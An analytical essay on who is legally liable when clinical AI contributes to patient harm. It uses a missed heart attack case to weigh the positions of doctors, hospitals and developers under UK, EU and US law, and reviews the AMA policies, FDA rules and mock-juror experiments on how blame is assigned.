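A hospital is normally liable for its employees' negligence, even if its managers did nothing wrong. It can also be negligent itself, for instance by buying software without testing it or by giving doctors too little time to check its output. A court can hold the doctor, the hospital and the developer liable for the same injury and divide the damages among them.

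### One missed diagnosis under three designs

Suppose the man with chest pain goes home with a diagnosis of muscle strain, has a heart attack that night, survives with permanent heart damage and sues. In every version, the triage note did not mention his pain at rest. The analysis below applies general principles, and courts in different countries could reach different results.

When the AI is a supervised tool, a doctor might read its "low risk" rating for a man with chest pain, ask few questions and discharge him. If he is harmed, he has a strong case against her, because a reasonable doctor would ask whether the pain comes on at rest. The AI's advice doesn't excuse her mistake. If the hospital employs her, it is liable for her negligence, and it may also be negligent itself if it left her to work alone with a dozen patients waiting. The developer can argue that its program worked correctly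 on the note it received and that the doctor was responsible for checking the result. The man's lawyers could reply that a safe program would have warned her that the note left out a key symptom.

A developer can strengthen its defence by stating in its contract that doctors make the final medical decisions. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, describes an Alabama wrongful death case over a screening tool for heart abnormalities, in which the developer escaped liability because its licensing agreement included such a term. This gives companies worried about lawsuits a strong reason to call their products tools, however much influence those products have in practice.

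In the collaborator design, the doctor records probable unstable angina, sees that the AI ranks muscle strain first, and changes her mind. She still makes the decision, so the patient can sue her. A human colleague who examined him and gave bad advice might also be liable, but an AI can't be, whatever the hospital calls it.

The collaborator design changes the evidence, because the record shows that she had the right diagnosis and dropped it after reading the AI's. This helps the man prove that the AI contributed to his injury, as he must to claim against the developer. It may hurt the doctor, who can no longer say that the case gave her no reason to suspect angina. If she had read the AI's answer first, nobody could establish what she would have thought without it. If she and the AI had both favoured muscle strain, she could argue that their agreement made her decision reasonable, but the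 argument would be weak if the AI had read her entry or if both had relied on the same note.

If the AI discharges the man with no doctor involved, he can bring claims against the developer and against the hospital, which let AI decide such cases and whose nurse wrote an incomplete note. Neither can argue that a doctor should have caught the error. But one missed heart attack doesn't prove that the program was defective or that the hospital was careless to choose it. If the program misses fewer heart attacks than doctors do, the hospital and the developer may both have acted reasonably, and he could get nothing, as can happen today when a careful doctor misdiagnoses a patient.

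| Design | Doctor | Hospital | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised tool | Main target, since she reviewed the output and signed | Answers for her if it employs her, and for unsafe staffing | Can point to her review |
| Collaborator | Still decides, with her first opinion on record | The same | The record may show that its advice changed her mind |
| AI alone | Not involved | Answers for leaving doctors out and for its staff's notes | Has no doctor's review to point to |

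### Blame for following and blame for refusing

A doctor who gets advice from an AI has to accept or reject it before she knows whether it is right. The patient can say that she should have checked if she accepts wrong advice, or that she ignored a warning if she rejects right advice. A court reviews her decision only after the outcome is known, when the right choice looks obvious.

Medical Economics' *Are physicians at fault for AI errors?* reports on a 2025 JAMA Health Forum article that described physicians as being in a "no-win" position, having to rely on opaque AI while remaining fully accountable for the results. The risks of following and rejecting AI advice are not always equal, though. In a 2019 JAMA article, the legal scholars Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen argued that doctors are safest when they follow the standard of care, whatever the AI recommends. That encourages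 doctors to use AI only to confirm what they would have done anyway, and discourages them from acting on unusual but correct advice, which is where a capable system could help patients most. The balance of risk would shift if using AI became part of the standard of care.

Bizcommunity's *Why ChatGPT can’t get you out of a medical malpractice claim*, an article for South African doctors, reports that malpractice insurers treat AI as a tool and "never as a peer", and that following its recommendation does not automatically meet the standard of care. For legal protection, the article recommends the clinician-first order, in which doctors finish their own examination before they consult the software. It also advises them to write down why they agreed or disagreed with it. The article calls the practitioner solely responsible for the outcome, which is too strong as a general statement of law because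 hospitals and developers can also be liable.

The same problem arises with clinical notes. According to a commentary on KevinMD (2026), when AI writes part of a note, the vendor disclaims responsibility and the clinician signs it. The note may later become evidence in a malpractice case. If an AI scribe records a normal heart examination that never took place, the doctor's signature makes the record her own statement, and she may struggle months later to convince a court that the software invented it.

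In June 2026, Medical Protection, a not-for-profit organisation that supports doctors and dentists in legal disputes, asked for changes to UK law because of this double exposure. *Doctors, Bots And The Buck* (Phillips, 2026), a commentary from the law firm Marks & Clerk, quotes its warning that clinicians risk becoming the "liability sink", the obvious target for a damages claim. A liability sink is a person who takes the legal blame for a system's failure despite having little control over the system. Medical Protection's concern covers AI scribes and triage programs as well as software that recommends treatments. The problem it describes is real, although it has a financial interest in the question because organisations of its kind help members meet the cost of claims.

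The idea is close to the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish's "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argued that the person nearest to an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for its failure, which protects the technology and the company behind it. One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Its autopilot switched off when ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots had to take over suddenly in confusing conditions. Public discussion focused more on their errors than on how automation had shaped their job.

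Elish's concept covers moral blame and public reputation as well as damages, so a doctor could be a moral crumple zone even if her hospital paid the whole claim. But it applies only when the blame exceeds her control. If she had ten minutes, the full record and the authority to keep the man in hospital, she had real control, and it would be fair to blame her for not asking about pain at rest. She had much less control if she had thirty seconds and a manager short of beds, but a court that looked only at her signature would treat both cases the same way.

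### The gap in UK product law

Medical Protection's main legal complaint is about the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which makes producers strictly liable for defective products. Courts in England and Wales have held that software alone is not a "product" under the Act. A patient injured by a faulty diagnostic program therefore normally has to prove that its maker was careless, whereas a patient injured by a faulty hip implant does not. Phillips adds that the position is not entirely settled and that the Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, plans to review product liability.

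The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts that publishes statements on how English law applies to new technology, considers that the Act covers AI built into a physical product, such as a smart fridge. By the same reasoning, the Act would cover AI built into an electrocardiogram machine, but not the same AI sold separately to run on the hospital's computers. Because of this gap, the man with chest pain would have a different claim depending on how the hospital bought the software.

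The taskforce published its views for consultation in early 2026, before Medical Protection's paper appeared, and planned a final statement for July. Its draft offers an answer to the complaint. Negligence law is flexible, so a court can examine everyone in the supply chain and ask what each owed the patient. Phillips gives the example of a court that blames both a hospital for introducing AI irresponsibly and a manufacturer for claims about its effectiveness that proved false. Strict liability would put the whole cost on the manufacturer, even if the hospital had used the software badly.

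The flexibility of negligence law is a good reason not to replace it, but strict liability could be added alongside it, as it already is for hip implants. Flexibility also does little to help a doctor when she has to make a decision. Phillips points out that there is no body of cases applying negligence law to medical AI, so doctors, hospitals and developers don't yet know what standard they have to meet. And a patient who must prove carelessness inside a company may need its design records and experts to interpret them, which many patients can't afford.

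Professional bodies could reduce the uncertainty fairly quickly. Courts take their guidance into account, so if a medical royal college set out what a doctor should check before accepting an AI's advice, it would influence what judges regard as reasonable. But if doctors were told to review every output fully and hospitals gave them no time to do so, they would breach the guidance every day.

### How the American Medical Association divides responsibility

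In October 2026, the AMA published two documents that divide responsibility among several parties. The first, dated 13 October, covers "agentic" AI, which can perform clinical functions with some independence. Kallur explains in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework* that a clinic should establish what the AI does, what evidence supports it, what it may do and under whose oversight, and who is accountable. The AMA wants accountability to depend on each participant's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm. The framework is voluntary.

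The second document, dated 29 October, addresses liability. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the AMA gives physicians, developers and healthcare organisations distinct responsibilities. The AMA argues that physicians can't be the barrier between AI and patient harm when much of AI's development and use is outside their control. *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?* (Muoio, 2026) describes the document as building on the earlier guidance.

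The four criteria from the first document give a fairly clear answer in the chest-pain case, though the AMA did not work through this example:

| Party | What it controlled | What it could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor | Her questions to the patient and the decision to discharge | Ask about pain at rest |
| Hospital | Staffing, the triage form and the choice of software | Add a required question about pain at rest to the form, and give her time to check |
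| Developer | How the program handles missing information | Refuse to rate a patient as low risk when key facts are missing |

The doctor's precautions would protect only this patient, whereas the hospital's and the developer's would also protect every later one. But the doctor was the only one of the three who could still help him that night.

*AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the AMA's October liability framework also targets indemnification clauses in vendors' contracts, in which one party promises to cover the other's legal costs. Suppose a court awards an injured patient $1 million and makes the hospital responsible for 60% and the developer for 40%. If the hospital has agreed to indemnify the developer, it may end up paying the whole million. The court's division of blame would then have little effect on the developer's budget,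 and therefore on its incentive to improve the software. A hospital could miss this risk if it checks only the product's accuracy figures before buying.

### The request for a liability shield

The AMA has sought limits on physicians' liability for AI since at least 2023. In November 2026, it went further and called for federal and state laws to protect physicians when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. Bettelheim reports that the AMA also wants AI companies to carry enough liability insurance and to disclose their products' limitations and performance. If a hospital, insurer or vendor requires physicians to use a particular AI product, the AMA wants that organisation to be held responsible for any harmful errors that result.

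The policy also calls for protecting physicians who choose not to use an AI tool or who decline its recommendation. NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice* reports that the AMA's House of Delegates, its policy-making body, voted on 9 November to seek this protection. Together, the two protections would address both parts of physicians' double exposure to liability.

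The AMA's best argument for shielding physicians from liability concerns errors they can't detect, since punishing physicians for those errors wouldn't make anyone safer. An AI might recommend a reasonable treatment based on incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis, and the physician may have no way to verify what information it used. A triage system might misjudge how ill a patient is without the attending physician ever knowing.

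The obvious objection is that a shield could weaken her reasons to check the errors she can detect. A formula that the American judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947 makes the point clearly. On his test, leaving out a precaution is negligent if

*B* < *P* × *L*

Here *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* is the probability that leaving it out leads to harm, and *L* is the size of the loss. Suppose five more minutes of questions cost $20 of a doctor's time and prevent a missed heart attack in one patient in 500, with an average loss of $500,000. Then *P* × *L* is $1,000, fifty times the cost of asking. Courts usually judge doctors by professional standards instead of this formula, but it shows how liability is meant to give doctors a financial reason to take worthwhile precautions. If the doctor or her insurer has to pay for the loss, asking is worth the $20. If a law protects her completely,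 she still bears that cost when she asks but owes no damages when she doesn't.

The objection is sound in theory, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Insurers or hospitals usually pay the damages, and doctors have other reasons to be careful, such as concern for their patients and fear of losing their licence. In Liu and Wu's trial, telling physicians that they were fully responsible did not measurably improve their diagnoses. A shield could also make patients safer if it moved the cost to developers, who can correct an error with a single fix for every hospital that uses the program.

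The shield's effect depends on what "as intended" means. If the intended use of a triage program includes asking the patient about his symptoms, a doctor who skipped the questions would have no protection, so she would still have an incentive to check. But vendors write the instructions, and a vendor could tell doctors to verify every output independently, which no busy clinic could do. After any injury, the vendor could then say that the doctor had not used the product as intended. This would have much the same effect as the licence in the Alabama case. A good shield would need a realistic definition of proper use, written by someone other than the vendor.

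A liability shield would also weaken the AMA's case for keeping AI a tool. That case relies on the physician to provide accountability that software can't, and a shield would leave her with authority over the decision but no liability for it. The AMA can reply that people shouldn't be held responsible for what they don't control, but this supports a shield only for errors that the physician had no reasonable chance of catching. A law based on the AMA's own October criteria would protect her when the AI used hidden or outdated data, but she would still be liable for not asking about pain at rest.

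Injured patients need someone who can pay, whichever rule a legislature adopts. Phillips notes that an AI provider may be in another country or insolvent by the time a patient sues. A liability shield without compulsory insurance could leave the patient with a valid claim against a company that has no money, so the AMA's insurance proposal is essential to its plan.

Hospitals and device makers are also making their case to legislators and regulators. Bettelheim reports that hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor how AI systems perform, because flaws in opaque systems are hard to identify. AdvaMed, which represents device makers, wants to avoid post-sale monitoring that adds burdens regardless of a product's risk. Each group's proposal would leave more of the work to others. Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that US courts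 are concluding that companies that design, train and deploy AI are responsible for what it does. If he is right, developers will bear more of the liability even without a new law.

### How the FDA's rules favour reviewable advice

Liability law applies after an injury, while regulation can influence the design before anyone uses the product. In the United States, a 2016 law exempts some decision-support software from FDA regulation as a medical device. The software has to meet four conditions:

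1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as an electrocardiogram.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions about preventing, diagnosing or treating disease.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis of its recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them.

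The fourth condition gives developers a reason to build a supervised tool, or a collaborator whose reasoning a clinician can inspect. An AI that diagnoses patients directly doesn't qualify for the exemption, because the third condition requires the user to be a health professional. In the chest-pain case, a program that analyses the electrocardiogram itself would fail the first condition and count as a device, even if it explained its answer well. A program that used only the nurse's note and the troponin result might qualify if it showed the doctor which facts led to "low risk".

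In January 2026, the FDA revised the guidance that explains how it interprets the law. In the 2022 version, the FDA generally expected exempt software to offer a list of options. Under the revision, it does not intend to enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate, provided the software meets the other conditions. This avoids artificial lists, but it also gives clinicians less to compare, so their ability to review the basis for the recommendation matters more.

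The law concerns whether the software makes it possible to review the basis of a recommendation, not whether anyone does so, and it does not require a hospital to give anyone time for the review. A doctor can review the reasons a language model gives, but she may not be able to tell from them how the model would behave if the facts were slightly different.

Exempt software can also perform badly without a regulator noticing. Cognizant's *Who is accountable when clinical AI gets it wrong?* (2026), a consultancy's blog post, cites the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used program that missed 67% of the patients with sepsis in an outside test. It had not gone through FDA clearance, so only the hospitals that used it were supervising it. Clearance would not necessarily have settled who was liable. Most AI devices reach the US market through a route that compares them with an existing device, and the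 Supreme Court has generally allowed patients to sue over devices that took this route. According to Bettelheim, the FDA is considering whether AI devices need a new regulatory framework.

US states are writing their own rules. KFF's *Rules Governing Human Oversight of AI in Health Care* (2026) reports that legislatures in 30 states passed 115 AI-related measures in 2026, and that 108 of these had become law by mid-October. Eight states limited health insurers' ability to deny or reduce coverage on the basis of AI alone. California passed a law requiring health facilities to ensure that clinicians keep their independent judgment when they use clinical AI. Pitts and Hennessy (2026) conclude in *What To Expect From Calif.'s Incoming Health AI Laws* that California hospitals and clinics, as well as developers, will be accountable for how AI behaves in patient care.

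California's approach puts the duty on the party that controls the schedule. A hospital that gives a doctor thirty seconds per case would struggle to argue that it had protected her independent judgment. Such state laws face some federal opposition. The Minnesota Medical Association's *MMA AI TaskForce SummaryReport and Recommendations 2026* (2026) describes a December 2025 executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws the White House considers too cumbersome. KFF expects Congress to be less likely to override such laws broadly once Democrats take control in January 2027.

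### Oversight and liability in the European Union

The EU's AI Act regulates oversight more directly. Article 14 requires developers to design "high-risk" AI, which includes many medical devices and emergency triage systems, so that people can oversee it effectively. The person overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret and override its output, and stop it. According to Cognizant's summary, Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk AI to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, monitor the system, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months.

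Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not require a clinician to approve each medical decision. The drafters could have written such a rule, since the Act requires two people, with some exceptions, to verify each match when AI identifies someone from a face or other physical feature. For other high-risk systems, the amount of oversight required depends on the risk, the context and how independently the system acts. A collaborator design can easily meet this requirement. AI that acts alone could also meet it in principle, if someone monitors it and can intervene.

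Hospitals have more time to prepare than the original Act gave them. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* that an amending law took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The first date applies to uses that the Act lists separately, such as emergency triage, and the second to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. Until the duties apply, a hospital can't assume that the developer of its AI has designed it to meet Article 14.

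The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies sooner, to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law. It treats software, including AI, as a product, which closes the gap that remains in England and Wales. It also makes claims easier to prove by letting courts order companies to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove that a product was defective or that the defect caused the injury, a court can presume either one once the patient has shown that it is likely.

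The directive also makes it harder to turn a doctor into a liability sink. A manufacturer can't reduce its liability to the patient by showing that someone else, such as a doctor who failed to check, also contributed to the injury. It can't exclude that liability by contract either. It may still try to recover part of the money from the hospital afterwards, so the doctor's mistake remains relevant, but the patient doesn't have to wait for the manufacturer and the hospital to settle that dispute.

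The patient still faces the question of what counts as a defect. If the triage program rated him as low risk because the nurse left out a symptom, the developer would say the program worked as designed. The directive makes it easier for him to get design documents and test results, which may show whether the developer knew that missing symptoms were a common problem. If the failure was the nurse's note or the doctor's hurried interview, he would have to rely on national negligence law, as before.

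### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah has tested letting AI renew prescriptions without a clinician reviewing each decision. In January 2026, the state announced an agreement with the health technology company Doctronic that covered certain prescriptions clinicians had already written for chronic conditions. The agreement was part of a programme that relaxes some rules for a company while the state studies a new use of AI. The AI could not start new medicines, and the agreement excluded controlled drugs such as strong painkillers.

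Politico reported at the launch that physicians would review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the AI handled that class alone, and that the AI would refer uncertain cases to a physician. Doctronic also had malpractice insurance covering the AI's work. The initial review therefore checks the system rather than each patient's renewal. If the AI made a dangerous error in 1% of renewals, 250 reviews would have about a 92% chance of including at least one. At one error in 1,000 renewals, the chance would be only about 22%, so a state would need to keep sampling renewals after the first 250 to find rare mistakes.

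Suppose the AI renews a blood pressure drug for a woman whose kidneys have deteriorated since her doctor prescribed it, and the drug injures her. Her doctor made a reasonable decision a year earlier and may not know about the renewal. She would most naturally sue Doctronic, which developed the software and made the decision to renew, and whose insurance could cover the damages. Because no doctor signed the renewal, Doctronic can't shift liability to one who did. The woman would still have to prove negligence or a defect, and the pharmacist who dispensed the drug may share the blame if the pharmacy's records showed the danger.

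Insurance pays for an injury but does not replace professional discipline. A medical board can suspend a doctor who repeatedly makes dangerous mistakes, while a state can respond to an AI's dangerous mistakes only by restricting or ending the company's permission to use it. That response could be stronger because it would stop the error for every patient at once, but it would also remove the service from everyone using it safely.

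Many doctors oppose this kind of arrangement. A resolution submitted to the AMA in March 2026 asked it to draft model laws declaring that AI will not substitute for a physician in prescribing, and barring the Federation of State Medical Boards from enabling independent licences for AI "providers". *Who can be licensed as a physician?* explains the policy the AMA has since adopted against licensing AI as a physician. According to KFF, the federation brought together a group in October 2026 to develop recommendations on clinical AI for medical boards. Even if AI is refused a licence, a state can make the company behind it answer for harm, as Utah's agreement did without treating the AI as a doctor.

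## How jurors and the public assign blame

When a malpractice case goes to trial in the United States, a jury often decides whether the doctor fell below the standard of care. Most cases settle out of court, according to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. But lawyers negotiate settlements with a likely verdict in mind, so jurors' opinions about AI can affect what a hospital pays even when there is no trial.

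Suppose a jury would award an injured patient $1 million if he won, and a trial would cost each side $100,000. If he has a 53% chance of winning, he should accept any offer above $430,000, and the hospital should be willing to pay up to $630,000. If he has a 75% chance, those figures rise to $650,000 and $850,000. The likely settlement is $220,000 higher, even though the doctor made the same mistake.

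Radiologists have particular reason to care how jurors assign blame. AuntMinnie's *Malpractice suits tied to diagnostic errors, rising costs* describes an analysis of nearly 400,000 malpractice cases, in which 71.3% of radiology claims involved a diagnostic error, compared with 27.6% in other specialties. Radiology payments averaged about $344,000 between 2010 and 2025. A radiologist who expects jurors to punish her for ignoring an AI's warning may accept warnings she believes are wrong, even though she has the authority to override them.

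### When the AI finds what the radiologist missed

In an experiment published in *NEJM AI* in May 2025, Michael Bernstein and Grayson Baird of Brown University and colleagues tested how jurors might react to such a disagreement. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that 652 people read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed, and another 682 read about one who missed lung cancer. Each person read one of five versions of the case and judged whether the radiologist had met her duty of care. The table shows the share who sided with the patient or the family.

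| What the AI did | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI in the story | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| Missed the abnormality too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| Missed it too, and jurors learned that 1% of its "clear" results are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| Found the abnormality | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| Found it, and jurors learned that 50% of its flags are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Jurors judged a radiologist who missed something significantly more harshly when the AI had correctly flagged it, but not significantly more leniently when the AI had agreed with her.

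In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), Bernstein attributes this to people's tendency to think AI is magic and never wrong. The effect of the error rates in the brain bleed case fits that explanation. But jurors might also have been harsher if the radiologist had ignored a human colleague who spotted the bleed. No version of the story included such a colleague, so the experiment can't show whether jurors penalized contradicting AI in particular or ignoring any correct warning.

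Error rates can also mislead jurors. Suppose 20 of 1,000 patients have a brain bleed, and a program flags 20 scans, half of them correctly. It marks the other 980 as clear, but 10 of those patients have a bleed. The program has missed half of the bleeds, yet its false omission rate, the share of "clear" results that are wrong, is about 1%, which sounds excellent. A flagged patient has a 50% chance of a brain bleed and clearly needs a second look, but the false discovery rate, the share of flags that are wrong, is also 50%, which makes the program sound useless. A defence lawyer could use either rate to make the radiologist look more careful than she was.

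In the lung cancer case, telling jurors the error rates changed the results by only six or seven percentage points. With about 136 people in each group, differences of that size could be due to chance. Publishing the software's error rate may not protect a hospital's doctors in every kind of case.

*Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026), an Axios article dated 23 November, reports that jurors sided with the plaintiff 72.9% and 78.7% of the time when the AI disagreed with the radiologist. These are the 2025 *NEJM AI* figures, so the article does not independently confirm them. It also cites Johns Hopkins researchers who wrote in *JAMA Health Forum* in 2025 that people consistently saw physicians as more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators.

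Bernstein told Bettelheim that he worries about defensive medicine, in which doctors order unnecessary scans and tests to avoid blame. Baird described the incentive to Penn State: "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you." Patients go through the anxiety and discomfort of follow-up. In the brain bleed case, accepting a false positive from the AI could do more serious harm. The radiologist was checking whether the patient could safely have t-PA, a drug that dissolves clots but makes bleeding worse. If she reports a bleed that isn't there, a patient whose stroke came from a clot may not get the treatment he needs.

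### Reading the scan once or twice

In a study published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, Bernstein and colleagues then asked whether the order of work affects blame. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) describes the case, in which a 50-year-old arrives at an emergency department with signs of a stroke. The AI correctly flags his CT scan as abnormal, but the radiologist reports no bleed. The patient receives t-PA and suffers irreversible brain damage.

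The 282 participants read one of two versions:

- In the single-read version, the radiologist looked at the scan once, after the AI had flagged it.
- In the double-read version, the radiologist read the scan without the AI, then read it again after the flag, and reached the same conclusion both times.

Of the 142 people who read the single-read version, 106 (74.7%) found that the radiologist had failed in her duty of care, compared with 74 of the 140 (52.9%) who read the double-read version. The difference is 22 percentage points, with a plausible range of about 11 to 33.

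Penn State's announcement says jurors were "almost 50% more likely" to side with the patient after a single reading, but the counts show they were 41% more likely. AJMC makes a bigger error in its second paragraph, where it reverses the result, although its figures match Penn State's percentages.

Reading the case before seeing the AI's result seems to cancel the extra blame that comes from contradicting the AI. The 52.9% is close to the 56.3% in the earlier experiment, where the same case involved no AI. But it is still more than half, and a radiologist who reads twice is about as likely to be blamed as one who never had the software.

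The study did not examine why jurors cared. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* suggests that they may reward a deliberate process and see a single reading as passive deference to the machine. But the radiologist overruled the machine, which is hard to call deference. Jurors may have thought that she dismissed a warning too quickly. The double-read version also changed two things, because the radiologist looked twice and formed her first opinion independently. A third version, with two readings after the flag, would show which of these mattered.

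The experiment also provides no evidence that reading twice catches more bleeds, since the fictional radiologist missed the bleed in both versions. Bernstein and colleagues plausibly expect double reading to reduce anchoring and automation bias, but in Fogliato and colleagues' experiment with dog X-rays, radiologists who read the images before seeing the AI's answers rarely changed their own, even though the AI was more accurate than they were. Double reading could therefore protect a hospital's radiologists in court without reducing the number of bleeds they miss.

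### What the legal protection costs

In AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026), Bernstein acknowledges that reading twice takes longer but should lower liability when the radiologist misses something. He thinks each practice has to weigh the extra time against the lower liability for itself.

By a rough calculation, liability alone seems a weak reason to read every scan twice. Suppose a second reading costs $10 in radiologist time, and a patient who wins a lawsuit receives the average radiology payment of $344,000. If double reading lowers the patient's chance of winning by 22 percentage points, it saves about $75,000 per lawsuit. It pays for itself only if there is at least one such lawsuit for every 7,500 scans. A lawsuit like this arises only if the AI finds something the radiologist misses, the mistake injures the patient, and the patient sues.

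The cost falls sharply if she reads every scan once without the AI and looks again only when the AI disagrees with her. If they disagree on 5% of scans, the extra cost averages 50 cents per scan, and the break-even point falls to one lawsuit in 150,000 scans. She would keep all the legal protection that the experiment measured, because she would have read twice any scan that the AI flagged and she called clear.

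This works only if she doesn't know the AI's answer when she first reads the scan. A program that moves suspicious scans to the front of the queue can reveal its answer before she opens the image. The hospital would also need software that records her first reading before it shows the AI's result. Otherwise, the patient's lawyers could question whether that reading took place.

The record that a collaborator design keeps can also count against a doctor. If the AI had ranked angina first for the man with chest pain, but the doctor had diagnosed muscle strain and sent him home, the patient's lawyers could show the jury both answers.

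### Accepting and rejecting advice on treatment

An older experiment examined advice about treatment rather than diagnosis. Researchers from Georgetown University and ETH Zurich asked 2,000 US adults to judge a doctor who had used AI when choosing the dose of a chemotherapy drug, according to Health Imaging's *Radiologists who follow AI-based recommendations may be safer from malpractice liability*. The AI recommended standard or nonstandard care, the doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed in every version.

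When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged doctors who accepted the advice more favourably than those who rejected it. When it recommended nonstandard care, doctors who rejected the advice were no safer from blame than those who accepted it (Medical Xpress, 2021). This complicates Price, Gerke and Cohen's advice that doctors are safest following the standard of care whatever the AI recommends. Lay people seem to favour doctors for following the AI as well as for following standard care.

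Every version of that story included an AI, so the experiment can't show whether following its advice reduces blame or rejecting it adds blame. The *NEJM AI* experiment had a group without AI, and its results suggest that rejecting the advice has the larger effect. Jurors clearly blamed the radiologist more for contradicting a correct flag, while agreeing with the AI made little difference unless jurors learned how rarely its "clear" results were wrong.

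### Whether wording shifts the blame

If jurors expect so much of AI, a company might escape some blame by describing its software as if it were a person. Petersen and Almor (2025) tested this in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, using a story about a chatbot called "Dr. A.I." that recommended a dangerous home cure for the common cold. Several people went to hospital and one died. In one version, Dr. A.I. "made an error when it recommended" the cure. In the other, the company had designed Dr. A.I. to give advice, and the recommendation "was generated by" it. Students rated the responsibility of the AI, the company and the patients from 1 to 100.

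| Average responsibility | AI as agent (57 students) | AI as instrument (65 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Company | 72 | 69 |
| AI | 50 | 49 |
| Patients | 43 | 42 |

The wording made almost no difference to the average responsibility ratings. The company's average was slightly higher when the wording made the AI the agent, the opposite of what Petersen and Almor had predicted. They caution that averages describe these ratings poorly because many students chose 0, 50 or 100. In a statistical model that included students' experience with AI, those with little experience assigned the AI more responsibility when it was the agent. Petersen and Almor also conclude that this wording led students at every level of experience to assign the company less responsibility, with a larger effect among the more experienced.

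The conclusion about the company is doubtful. In the model, the effect of the wording and its interaction with experience have opposite signs, which normally means the effect shrinks or reverses as experience grows. The sample was also small, and most of the students had very little experience with AI. The study justifies testing the idea again, but it is too weak to show that careful phrasing lets companies avoid blame.

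The experiment also couldn't test whether the title "Dr." matters, because both groups read about "Dr. A.I." The story included no clinician, so the results can't show whether a human-sounding name would reduce or increase the blame placed on a doctor who works with the software.

### Sharing blame with a machine

People may partly blame an AI even when they regard it as a tool. In *Intelligence brings responsibility*, Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023) asked 746 people about a driver at a junction with poor visibility. The car had an AI assistant, either active or switched off, that advised through speech or a vibrating steering wheel. Participants rated how far they agreed that the driver and the AI were each responsible, from −100 to 100.

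When the car crashed, having the assistant active rather than off lowered the driver's rating by 28 points and raised the AI's by 47. The driver still scored 68 points higher than the AI. When the driver avoided a crash, the active AI got about as much credit as the driver. Participants called the assistant a tool in every version, and whether it spoke or vibrated made no difference.

Longin and colleagues repeated the crash story with 194 people and a warning system that did not use AI. They report that responsibility was shared only when AI was involved. There is good evidence that the ordinary system gained no responsibility when it was active, but the evidence about the driver is weaker. His average rating still fell by 17 points, with a plausible range of 6 to 29 that overlaps with the fall in the AI version, so any kind of help may excuse a driver a little.

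The preprint *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) seems to point the other way. In four studies, 1,801 people read about a two-member team that had mishandled bank loans, and it was unclear which member had caused the problem. Participants divided 100 points of responsibility between a human and a partner, who was either an AI or another employee. The human received 7 to 14 points more when the partner was an AI. This happened even when participants imagined themselves as the human.

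Nyilasy and colleagues propose that this happens because people see an AI as less free to choose its actions, so the human looks like the one who could have acted differently. In the study that measured this perception, it accounted for a little under half of the effect. They did not preregister their four studies (publish the plans in advance), and all four concerned bank loans. They also argue that working in a team with AI differs from using it as a tool, but none of the studies included a version in which the AI was a tool.

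The results conflict less than they appear to, because the experiments compare the human with different people.

| Experiment | What happened | Compared with | Blame on the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bernstein and colleagues, 2025 | AI was right, radiologist was wrong | A radiologist without AI | Higher |
| Bernstein and colleagues, 2025 | Both were wrong | A radiologist without AI | About the same |
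| Longin and colleagues | Crash with the AI assistant active | A driver with the assistant off | Lower |
| Nyilasy and colleagues | Unclear who was at fault | A human with a human partner | Higher |

Working with an AI instead of alone may reduce the blame a person receives, but by less than working with another person would. Observers in the bank studies gave the human about 65 points out of 100 when the partner was an AI, and 51 to 55 when the partner was another employee. The managers in the study by Wiles and colleagues also gave some responsibility to the AI.

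The radiology results differ mainly because the AI was right, so its flag was evidence that the radiologist could have avoided the mistake. The mock jurors also judged only the radiologist and could not assign part of the blame to the AI. A doctor who follows wrong AI advice may be in a position more like the driver's, and jurors may excuse her a little. But neither the driving study nor the bank studies involved patients, and a clinician's professional duty could change how people divide the blame.

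### From online readers to a real jury

The mock jurors each read a short account alone and answered one question about the duty of care. A real jury hears witnesses and lawyers for both sides, sometimes for weeks, and must agree on a verdict. It must also decide whether the mistake caused the injury. Relias Media's *Artificial Intelligence Viewed Favorably by Juries, Research Suggests* quotes Stremitzer, who co-authored the chemotherapy experiment, calling it "just one piece of the complex picture" and pointing to expert testimony and the dynamic with jurors at trial.

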